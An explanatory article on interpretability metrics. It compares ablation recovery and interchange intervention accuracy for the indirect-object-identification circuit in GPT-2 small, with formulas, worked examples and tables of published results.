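# Where interchange intervention accuracy and ablation recovery disagree about circuits

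## What the two scores measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers can read all of a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output), but there are far too many to explain one by one. So they look for smaller structures. One of the main kinds is a circuit, a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

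Researchers commonly test such a claim with two kinds of score. Ablation recovery measures how much of the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit. Interchange intervention accuracy tests whether the network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher copies an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and counts how often the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Papers report either score as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Several well-studied circuits don't do well on both, although one would expect a good circuit to. Many of these cases come from a single task in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

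### Heads, layers and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of the model's 12 layers computes something from the stream and adds the result back in.

A layer contains 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it spreads a fixed total of attention over that token and the ones before it, then copies a transformed version of their information to that position. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

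Every component adds its output to a shared stream that all later components can read. The model is therefore a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to each later one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of whole heads and MLPs. A circuit is a part of this graph. Some researchers specify it as a list of nodes and others as a list of edges, and some also fix the token positions at which each component counts. The choice between nodes and edges matters in testing because overwriting a node changes what every later component receives, while overwriting an edge changes the input of just one (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

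### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Miller and colleagues consider the most studied circuit in any language model. The task is to complete a sentence with the right name. After the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that name is "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, and "John", who appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A simple rule gets every prompt right: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

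GPT-2 small nearly always gets them right too, giving the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The logit difference, or margin, is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. It averaged 3.56, and a margin of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information in two steps: previous token heads copy the first "John" onto the token that follows it (here "went"), and the induction heads at the second "John" use that copy to find the token. Four S-inhibition heads at the last token of the prompt attend to the second "John", and their output steers the name mover heads away from the repeated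 subject. The three name mover heads, also at the last token, put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The remaining two classes of heads complicate this account. The two negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way as the regular name movers but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong. The eight backup name mover heads do not normally move the right name to the output, but they take over that job when a researcher disables the regular name movers. This makes it harder to learn what a head does by removing it.

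Wang and colleagues also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads. The position signal encodes where the repeated name first appeared and reduces the name movers' attention to that position, whatever name is there. The token signal encodes the name itself, "John", and reduces their attention to that name wherever it appears. On an ordinary prompt, both signals direct attention away from the same name.

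### Ablation recovery

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that lacks the information of interest. Researchers score a circuit by running the model on ordinary prompts, ablating everything outside the circuit, and comparing the resulting margin with the full model's. They usually choose among three kinds of replacement value.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zeros. It is the simplest option but also the crudest, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may depend on an activation's average value as a constant offset, and zeroing also removes that offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

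Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The average at a name mover head therefore still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. They averaged each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. They ablated only attention heads, so ablating "everything outside the circuit" left the MLPs intact.

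Resample ablation replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. This too keeps what the two inputs have in common. Its advantage is that the model does produce the replacement value on some text, which may not be true of an average. But if the other input has a different right answer, the replacement can push the model towards that answer as well as removing support for the original one.

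Senthil Kumar writes the edge version of resample ablation as a sum. Each edge from a writing component w to a reading component r has a gate z, equal to 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, and the reader receives

input to r = sum over w of [ z · a(w) + (1 − z) · ã(w) ]

where a(w) is what w writes on the original prompt and ã(w) what it writes on a corrupted one, identical in form but with another answer. Edges in the circuit pass the original signal and all others pass the corrupted one.

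With the replacement settled, the plainest form of the score is

ablation recovery = F(C) / F(M)

Here F(C) is the average margin when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) is the average margin of the full model M. At 100% the circuit has the same margin as the model. Above 100% its margin is larger than the model's, so something outside the circuit was lowering the model's margin. Below zero, the circuit favours the wrong name. The published IOI circuit scores 87%.

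The formula takes a margin of zero as the floor, which is reasonable if a fully ablated model has no preference between the two names. Under some ablations it has one. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), which compares interpretability methods on common tasks, therefore subtracts the floor:

normalised recovery = ( m(C) − m(empty) ) / ( m(M) − m(empty) )

Here m is the researcher's chosen measure of behaviour, such as the margin, and "empty" is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The two formulas agree when the empty circuit's margin is zero, but otherwise they can give very different values. Suppose the full model has a margin of 3.5, and the researcher resamples from prompts with the opposite answer, so that the empty circuit has a margin of −3.5. A circuit with a margin of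 zero then has a plain recovery of 0% and a normalised recovery of 50%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a close variant of the normalised score for experiments that run in the opposite direction, starting from a corrupted prompt and restoring original activations in the chosen components. This variant also clips the score to between 0 and 1, which makes the statistics easier but reports a 130% recovery as 100%.

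### Interchange intervention accuracy

Unlike ablation recovery, interchange intervention accuracy requires an account of what a circuit computes. It comes from work on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought to the analysis of language networks. It starts from a causal model, which is the algorithm the network supposedly follows, written as variables and rules for computing each from the others.

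Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The causal model computes the intermediate sum x + y, then adds z. The researcher next proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable of the causal model to a part of the network. For example, the researcher might propose that a certain set of hidden units holds x + y. A variable together with its proposed part of the network is called an aligned variable.

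An interchange intervention tests that proposal using two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activation at the aligned part, then runs the network on the base with that part set to the recorded value. The researcher also makes the same swap in the causal model. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6 on its own, and the source is (4, 5, 6). With x + y taken from the source, the causal model computes 9 + 3 = 12. The pair counts as a success if the network also outputs 12. The network would still output 6 if the aligned units played no part in the answer, and it would output 15 if they held the complete total. Both outputs count as failures, even though the units matter a great deal in the second case.

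Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this into a percentage and named it interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a variable V of the causal model, aligned with the part P of the network, it is

IIA = (1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs (b, s) of 1[ H(b, V from s) = N(b, P from s) ]

H(b, V from s) is the causal model's answer on base b with V set to its value on source s. N(b, P from s) is the network's answer on b with P set to its value on s. For a language model, this answer is usually the token with the highest logit. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The sum covers every ordered pair of inputs in principle, but researchers draw a sample because there are too many pairs to test in practice.

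A network can answer correctly on every input and still score below 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network that computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, one equal to 0.45p + 0.05q and the other to 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It answers correctly on all four inputs. Under the proposed alignment, the first unit holds p and the second holds q. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the first unit is swapped. The causal model has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so its answer is "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and answers "false". The sum exceeds 1 only when both 0.05 cross-terms are included, and this swap loses them. The network fails six of the 32 tests (16 ordered pairs for each of two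 variables), for an IIA of 81.25%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a pair as a success only if the network matches the causal model for every variable. In the "p and q" network, the six failures fall on six different pairs out of 16, so this rule lowers the network's score from 81.25% to 62.5%.

The choice of pairs matters at least as much. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that if base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy. More generally, an irrelevant component can pass on any pair where the causal model predicts no change. The 2021 work on language networks dealt with this by singling out "impactful" pairs, where the swap should change the answer. An IIA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its pairs were impactful.

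*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 small on the IOI task using only impactful pairs, in which the two prompts repeat different names and so have different answers. The test replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with their outputs on the source prompt. It succeeds if the model then gives the source's answer the higher logit. He, Wu and colleagues measured the success rate of every subset of the 14 most influential heads, 16,384 subsets in all, on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

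The swap in that experiment replaces the heads' entire outputs at that token. This is whole-state patching, which exchanges the full activation at a site and involves no learning. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a subspace of the activation so that swapping it produces the answer the causal model predicts.

### Where the scores part

Papers use overlapping names for the operation behind both scores, which is to overwrite an activation with its value on another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives "activation patching" as another name for the interchange intervention. Miller and colleagues use the same phrase for resample ablation, which Senthil Kumar calls "interchange ablation". Readers can tell which score a paper reports from where the researcher overwrites activations,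 what they compare the result with, and how they interpret it, but not from the paper's terminology.

Ablation recovery overwrites everything outside the circuit, so the circuit runs alone. An interchange intervention overwrites one part of the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running, including the components outside the circuit. If a second route through the model carries the same information as the part under test, an interchange intervention leaves that route in place, which can keep the answer from changing. An ablation test that keeps only the first route removes the second, so the circuit scores well if it can do the task, whether or not the model normally relies on it.

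The two scores also use different standards of comparison. Ablation recovery compares the altered model's output with the unaltered model's, so one can compute it for any list of heads, even a random one, without knowing what they do. Wang and colleagues found most of their heads by measuring effects on the margin and worked out the heads' functions afterwards. IIA requires the algorithm first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where", because researchers write down a candidate algorithm and then search for the place in the network that implements it. Geiger and colleagues wanted this extra requirement. They objected that methods that give each component a single number for its contribution leave out what information the component holds and what the network combines it with. However, a low IIA is ambiguous, because the algorithm may be wrong,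 or it may be right and the alignment wrong. Recovery can be high even when the researchers' account of what each head does is mistaken.

The two scores also differ in how they measure the model's output. Ablation recovery uses the margin, which is continuous, while an interchange test on a single pair is either right or wrong. If an intervention reduces the margin from 3.5 to 0.5, ablation recovery shows a loss of 86%, but the model's answer is the same as before, so a test based only on the answer shows no change.

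Researchers can also mix these choices. Senthil Kumar ablates everything outside the circuit but scores the result by accuracy, checking only whether the correct token still outranks a fixed set of alternatives. Geiger and colleagues describe ablation itself as a form of causal abstraction with a very simple causal model. Still, the usual combinations are distinct enough that Asiaee sorts interpretability claims into two corresponding classes, those that say a simpler object preserves the network's causal behaviour and those that say some set of components supports a behaviour. Asiaee's statistical method covers both, because each can be reduced to an average over inputs and interventions, but Asiaee states explicitly that they answer different scientific questions. That seems right, so a gap between the scores does not by itself mean that someone made a mistake.

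### One margin made of two signals

The effect of the reading alone is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose the margin on IOI prompts is always 3.5, the sum of a position signal worth 2.0 and a token signal worth 1.5. Each signal adds its value when it points to the right name and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. Removing a signal sets its contribution to zero.

| Intervention | Position | Token | Margin | Share of 3.5 | Answer |
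|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 100% | Mary |
| Remove position | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 43% | Mary |
| Remove token | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 57% | Mary |
| Reverse position | −2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −14% | John |
| Reverse token | +2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 14% | Mary |

The two signals have nearly equal ablation recovery scores. A circuit with only the token signal recovers 43% of the margin, and one with only the position signal recovers 57%. From these figures, a researcher would conclude that both signals matter and that position matters somewhat more.

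The interchange test here uses a causal model with one variable, "which of the two names to avoid", and a rule that outputs the other name. We align the variable with one signal at a time and use only source prompts on which that signal points the other way, so the causal model predicts that every answer flips. With the position signal, every answer does flip, because −2.0 + 1.5 is below zero, and the IIA is 100%. With the token signal, 2.0 − 1.5 is above zero, so no answer flips and the IIA is 0%.

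In this additive setting, reversing a signal reduces the margin by twice the signal's value, so the answer flips only when the signal makes up more than half of the margin. Because IIA jumps from 0% to 100% at that point, two signals of nearly equal size can get opposite scores if one is just below half and the other just above. If three equal signals made up the whole margin, each would score 0%, since reversing any one of them would not flip the answer.

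The same run of the model can produce both scores. Reversing the token signal is an interchange intervention on that signal. It is also a resample ablation of everything except the position signal, with prompts of the opposite answer as the replacement. The margin is 0.5 under either description. With the empty circuit at −3.5, the normalised recovery of the position-only circuit is (0.5 + 3.5) / 7, or 57%, the same as before. The run therefore counts as a partial success for position under ablation recovery and a complete failure for token under interchange intervention accuracy.

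The 0% also depends on the prompt pairs and the causal model. If half the source prompts had the same token signal as the base, the swap would change nothing on those pairs, the causal model would predict no change, and the token signal's IIA would rise to 50% with no change in the network. The token signal would score 100% under a different causal model, one that has both signals as variables and a rule that position determines the answer whenever they disagree, because that model would correctly predict that reversing the token signal leaves the answer unchanged. But that model gives the token signal no influence on the answer, even though the signal supplies 43% of the margin. An algorithm that outputs only a name cannot represent a contribution that changes the margin but never the name.

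The example simplifies a measurement by Wang and colleagues. They took the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from prompts in which one or both signals were altered, and inserted them into the model's runs on the original prompts. The baseline margin was 3.55. To reverse only the position signal, they swapped the two names in the first clause, which moved the first mention of "John" but kept him as the subject of the second clause. The average margin fell to −0.99. It fell to 1.77 with only the token signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. When they took the heads' outputs from prompts with random names, which made the token signal uninformative, the margin was 2.45, or 69% of the baseline. A sum of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for token, each negative when its signal is reversed, fits their results with an average error of 7% of the baseline margin. Position is further ahead of token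 than in the invented numbers, but in both cases reversing only the position signal makes the average margin negative, and reversing only the token signal does not.

These are averages, and real prompts vary. An average margin of −0.99 doesn't show how many individual answers changed, which is what IIA measures. In the invented example, if the margin after each swap were normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, reversing position would flip 69% of the answers and reversing the token signal would flip 31%.

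## The published IOI circuit recovers 87% of the margin, but its middle step passes about 65% of interchange tests

The S-inhibition heads are the middle step of the IOI circuit, between the heads that detect the repeated name and the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit with all other attention heads ablated, it kept 87% of the full model's margin. Senthil Kumar later left all of GPT-2 small running and swapped only the signal between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The answer changed as the algorithm predicts on 64.5% of prompt pairs.

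### The circuit on its own

Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token where they claim it acts. For example, an S-inhibition head belongs to the circuit at the last token, and a duplicate token head at the second "John". Counted this way, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. For the ablation test, they set all the other combinations to their averages over three-name prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Averages over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

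The full model's margin averaged 3.56 and the circuit's averaged 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Because the score compares two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a circuit whose margin was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would score 100%.

Wang and colleagues also built a smaller "naive" circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the published circuit's. They still preferred the larger circuit because of a test they call completeness, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two margins stay close. The naive circuit's margin often diverged from the model's, because the model had backup heads that could take over and that the naive circuit lacked.

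The 26-head circuit did better on this test but did not fully pass. The two margins stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the S-inhibition heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, some made the margins differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

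They also ablated the middle step by itself, and by this measure the circuit depends heavily on it. The intact circuit's margin was 2.62 in this test, somewhat lower than the 3.10 in the main test. Removing all four S-inhibition heads reduced the margin to 0.24, and restoring any one of them raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01.

### Swapping the middle step's signal

Senthil Kumar ran the interchange test to check circuit condensation, a method for making circuits smaller. Most circuit discovery leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks for edges that can be removed without losing the behaviour. Condensation also trains the model so that the behaviour depends on fewer edges.

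The procedure starts with every edge open and adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of the fixed original ones. Each round ranks the open edges by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and closes the lowest 30%. A closed edge carries the value it has on a corrupted prompt. For IOI, this prompt keeps the first clause but replaces the second "John" with a third name. The adapter then trains for up to 500 steps to reproduce the original model's output probabilities through the remaining edges.

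The procedure accepts a round only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of its starting value, both for the circuit and for the adapted model with all its edges open. The adapted model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, must also rise by no more than 5%. If a round fails, the procedure returns to the last accepted state and tries a smaller cut.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, condensation left a median of 58 of 2,041 edges. For comparison, Senthil Kumar ranked the original model's edges in a similar way and kept just enough of them to match the condensed circuit's accuracy. This circuit, called "frozen" because its weights do not change, needed 256 edges.

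The causal model for the interchange test follows Wang and colleagues' algorithm. Its intermediate variable is the name to avoid, which Senthil Kumar aligned with the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The test swapped the same edges in the unmodified model, the frozen circuit and the condensed circuit, with 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds.

| | Unmodified GPT-2 small | Frozen circuit | Condensed circuit |
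|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original | Original | Adapted |
| Open edges | 2,041 | 256 | 58 |
| Heads | 144 | 61 | 24 |
| Heads from the published circuit | 26 | 25 | 17 |
| IIA for the S-inhibition variable | 64.5% | 73.5% | 93.0% |
| Range over the three seeds | 64.0–65.0% | 71.5–74.0% | 91.0–94.5% |
| Control: random edges | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Control: sham hypothesis | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The random-edge control swaps edges from heads with no published role in the task. It almost never produces the predicted answer, so the S-inhibition result depends on which edges are swapped. This also means that nearly all the pairs were impactful, since an irrelevant edge would pass on any pair that was not. The sham control, which repeats the test on a task with no published role map, also scores close to zero. Swaps can still change the unmodified model's answer as predicted, since it passes nearly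 every test on the name movers' own output.

With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 64.5% is about 58% to 71%. Results on the unmodified model differ by at most one point across the three seeds, but independent samples of this size would usually differ by several points. The seeds probably share most of their pairs, so the precision is closer to that of 200 pairs than of 600.

### Two different runs of the model

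The 87% and the 64.5% come from different runs of the model on separately generated prompts. The 87% is a ratio of margins and the 64.5% is based on a count of answers, so the 22-point difference between them is not meaningful.

The 87% recovery supports the claim that these 26 heads can do most of the task when the other heads contribute nothing specific to the prompt. The 64.5% pass rate counts against a stronger claim, that the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers determines the answer in the intact model. One circuit can produce both results because the ablation test lets its heads influence each other along any route, whereas the interchange test changes only the signal between those two groups of heads.

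If contributions to the margin roughly add up, as in the made-up two-signal example, the swapped edges supply more than half of the margin on about 65% of the pairs. They may still supply 40% on many of the other pairs, so we also can't conclude that GPT-2 small uses some other mechanism on 35% of prompts.

### Why about a third of the swaps fail

One likely reason is that the S-inhibition heads also influence the answer through edges that the test did not swap. Senthil Kumar's graph gives each attention head its own output but gives the 12 heads in a layer one shared input, since the total of 2,041 edges is only possible that way. The three name movers are in layers 9 and 10. If the swapped edges end at those two layers, the S-inhibition heads still send the base prompt's signal to the attention heads in layer 11 and to the later MLPs. That could matter, because *Is This the Subspace You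 Are Looking for?* (2023), which also analyses this circuit, places the heads that pick up the signal in layers 9, 10 and 11.

Larger swaps support this explanation. To reverse both signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the entire output of all four S-inhibition heads, so every later component received the change. The average margin almost completely reversed, to −3.16. They did not report flip rates, but if the margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation below about 2.4, more than 90% of the answers would have flipped.

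He and colleagues did count flips. In GPT-2 small, replacing the whole last-token output of three heads gives the source's answer on more than 90% of pairs. No single head or pair of heads reached that rate. They searched for heads by their effect on the answer rather than by their published role, so this does not directly test the S-inhibition step. But it shows that the unmodified model can pass over 90% of such tests when a swap reaches everything downstream.

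The missing influence more likely comes from the four S-inhibition heads through other routes than from inhibition carried by heads outside the published circuit. Removing the four heads left the circuit with a margin of only 0.24, and the completeness test found a similar margin after removing them from the full model. If other heads supplied much of the same information, the full model should have kept a larger margin. However, the greedy search by Wang and colleagues shows that the circuit's 26 heads do not account for everything the model can do.

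The comparison between the unmodified model and the frozen circuit points to the same conclusion. Both have the original weights, and Senthil Kumar swapped the same edges in each. The frozen circuit differs only in closing 1,785 other edges, and its IIA is nine points higher. Some of the closed edges had presumably been supporting the base prompt's answer against the swap. But with only about 200 distinct pairs, the nine-point difference is merely suggestive.

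The causal model may also account for some of the failed tests. It has a single variable for the name to avoid, but the S-inhibition heads send separate position and token signals, and the position signal is stronger. The result can therefore depend on how the source prompts order the names. *MIB* uses a causal model for IOI with a separate variable for each signal.

Suppose the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A source that begins "When Mary and John" and repeats "Mary" reverses both the token signal and the position signal. A source that begins "When John and Mary" and repeats "Mary" reverses only the token signal, because the repeated name still comes second in the first clause. The causal model predicts "John" in both cases. But Wang and colleagues found that reversing only the token signal left the average margin positive, so the second kind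 of source would usually fail the interchange test.

If 35% of the sources were of that kind, the unmodified model would score about 65% even if the swapped edges carried both signals in full. This is possible because Senthil Kumar's prompts come in both orders. Reporting the pass rate separately for each order would show whether this is the case. But name order cannot explain the whole table, because the condensed circuit passes 93% of the same tests.

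The condensed circuit differs from the other two in size as well as in its weights, and Senthil Kumar acknowledges that size may affect the comparison. To check, the study cut the frozen circuit down to the same number of edges as the condensed one. In two of the three seeds it then did no better than chance on the task itself. In the third it still got 88.5% of prompts right, and it passed 84.5% of the interchange tests, against 96.5% for the condensed circuit. (That last figure is above the range in the table, so the two comparisons must differ in some detail.)

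In that one seed, closing edges raised IIA from about 65% to 84.5% without changing the weights. Ordinary mistakes may explain part of the remaining gap, since a circuit that gets 11.5% of prompts wrong before any swap is unlikely to pass many more than 88.5% of the tests. Most of the rise from the unmodified model to the condensed circuit could therefore come from isolating the middle step from the rest of the model. One surviving seed is weak evidence for this, but the result fits the other evidence about unswapped routes.

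The altered weights matter at least because they keep a circuit of 58 edges working, and they may also make it easier to steer. Throughout training, the closed edges carry values from a prompt with a different subject, and the adapter learns to produce the original answer from the open edges despite those values. This resembles training for an interchange test, although the training objective doesn't include one. Testing the adapted model with all 2,041 edges open would have separated the effect of the weights from the effect of isolation, but Senthil Kumar reports only the three versions in the table.

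So the 93% is evidence about the condensed circuit, not about the original GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit chooses the same name as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts, but two networks can compute the same outputs differently. The condensed circuit also lacks nine of the 26 published heads, including the whole previous-token stage. Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

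### Causal scrubbing: keeping only the named paths

Alexandre Variengien, who worked on the original circuit, later tested it with a stricter form of ablation that is also relevant to these other routes. The method comes from *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Variengien and most of the original team worked. The proposal argues that researchers had been judging their explanations by ad hoc tests and needed a general way to check how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour.

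An explanation in this method specifies paths through the model as well as components. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes how, if the explanation treats a component as unimportant for a path, the researcher replaces the component's activation on that path with its activation on another input. The researcher computes a separate copy of a head for each path, so the same head can have its real value on one path and a replacement on another.

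In the published diagram, the induction heads' output at the second "John" goes to the S-inhibition heads and not directly to the name movers. The original ablation test kept or removed whole heads, so that output could still reach the name movers directly. Under causal scrubbing, the S-inhibition heads receive the induction heads' real output, while the name movers receive a version from another prompt.

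Variengien used a simple form of the method, in which paths in the circuit received the original prompt and all other paths received a prompt from the same template with random names. The full method also swaps activations inside the circuit between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, which amounts to many interchange interventions. Variengien left out these swaps, so this version is a form of ablation recovery and does not test what the S-inhibition heads represent.

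In the first experiment, Variengien let the MLPs operate on every path, since the original work had not studied them. The attention heads could use only the connections in the published diagram. The diagram separates connections to a head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, from connections to its values, which determine what it copies. The average margin was 1.85, or 50% of the original.

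The second experiment also restricted the MLPs. Within the circuit, it kept only direct connections between heads, and the name movers' keys and values could come only from the first MLP at the two names. The margin fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

Results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in the first experiment, larger than the average margin. Variengien gives the same standard deviation for the second experiment but converts it to a different percentage, so one of those figures is probably a mistake. If the margins were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about 19% of prompts in the first experiment and about 35% in the second. The full model does so on 0.7%. With 100 prompts, the 50% average is accurate to within about 12 percentage points.

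Variengien gave two reasons why 50% is so far below 87%. Replacing activations with values from another prompt does more damage in this case than replacing them with averages, and keeping only certain paths is stricter than keeping whole heads. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and the 87% is known to be sensitive to the ablation method. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but the result was not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

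That seems a fair reading of the first experiment. The second is harder to reconcile with the idea that the diagram describes most of what the model does, although the restrictions on MLPs go beyond what the original paper claimed. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the task, and that many other paths also matter but have no short description.

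The interchange result is consistent with the scrubbing result. The model keeps about half of its margin when only the named paths are intact. Giving the named edges the opposite signal changes the answer on somewhat more than half of the pairs, roughly as expected if those edges typically supply a little over half of the margin. The match is loose because scrubbing restricts every stage of the circuit, while Senthil Kumar swapped only the link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

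## The same IOI circuit under mean, resample and zero ablation

Miller and colleagues varied, one at a time, the kinds of choices that Variengien's path test had changed together. They kept the published IOI circuit fixed and changed only how they measured recovery. The scores ranged from below 0% to well above 100%. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies and found no two alike.

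### Six choices behind the 87%

The 87% depends on six choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested the circuit. Miller and colleagues tried an alternative to each. The replacement values in the table come from three-name prompts.

| Choice | Published test | Alternative | Recovery with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections between heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
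| Replacement value | Average | Single prompt | Lower |
| Token positions | Circuit heads count only where they act | Circuit heads count everywhere | Lower |
| Averaging set | About seven prompts per template | More prompts | Higher |
| Name order | Both orders together | Only prompts that open with the repeated name | Higher |
| Averaging the score | Ratio of average margins | Average of each prompt's ratio | Much higher |

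The first row matters most for the published claim. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, so their test preserved connections between circuit heads that their diagram leaves out. Ablating by connection removes those connections, and the typical score rises to about 150% even though less of the model is intact. The extra connections must therefore lower the margin on balance. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because ablating connections at the stated positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

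Recovery also falls when the test does not distinguish between token positions, even though more of the model is then intact because each circuit head keeps its real output at every token.

This is not a general rule. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that a small model uses to complete documentation for Python functions, and its score fell when they restricted heads to their stated positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits that copy a sequence of tokens in Pythia language models. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The connections left out of a circuit can help or hinder it, so neither version of the test is always more lenient.

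These results make Variengien's 50% harder to explain. That test also kept only the named connections between heads, but the margin fell. Variengien partly blamed resampling, but Miller and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between using averages and single prompts when they ablated connections. They did find one when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001). The replacement prompts may matter more. Miller and colleagues used prompts with three different names, which have no right answer. Variengien's prompts had a new subject and a new indirect object, so they still repeated a name and had a right answer. Every path outside the circuit therefore carried a complete set of signals for a different IOI problem. The two tests may also have treated the MLPs differently, so the replacement prompts are only one possible explanation.

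The second and fourth rows of the table are closely related because averaging over one prompt is the same as resample ablation. As the averaging set grows, the contributions of particular names cancel out and the part common to all the prompts remains. This fits the lower score with a single prompt and the steady rise as the set gets larger. If the names contribute independently, an average over seven prompts still has about 38% (1/√7) of the name-specific variation of a single prompt. The published 87% therefore includes some damage from leftover names, and a larger averaging set would have given a higher figure for the same circuit.

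The fifth row concerns name order. The running example begins "When Mary and John" and has the order called ABBA, where A is the indirect object and B the subject. The circuit recovers more of the margin on BABA prompts, which begin "When John and Mary". The published figure pools the two orders, so it depends on their proportions in the dataset.

### Averages that hide individual prompts

The order of averaging and dividing can change the score greatly. Suppose the full model has a margin of 0.1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the circuit has margins of 2 and 4. Dividing the average margins gives a recovery of 85%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives recoveries of 2,000% and 57%, which average 1,029%. The published formula divides the averages, which in effect weights each prompt's recovery by the model's margin, so prompts with model margins near zero have little effect on the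 score. If the researcher divides first, those prompts can dominate the result.

Small denominators also explain the most extreme scores, such as the recoveries of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues found on single prompts. Negative scores can mislead too. If the model slightly favours the wrong name, with a margin of −0.1, and the circuit favours the right one, with a margin of 2, the recovery is −2,000%. A negative score on a single prompt may therefore mean that the circuit favours the right name when the model doesn't. With the ratio of averages, a negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name on average, because the model's average margin is positive.

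Recovery varied widely even among typical prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so two ordinary prompts could easily have recoveries of 60% and 110%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit should have low variance as well as the right mean, since otherwise researchers may have selected it partly because the components' errors cancel.

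Two other results suggest that the circuit does behave differently from the model on individual prompts. Variengien put the standard deviation of the full model's margin at around 30% of its average. In the first path test, the standard deviation was 57% of the full model's average, so isolating the circuit added variation. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small.

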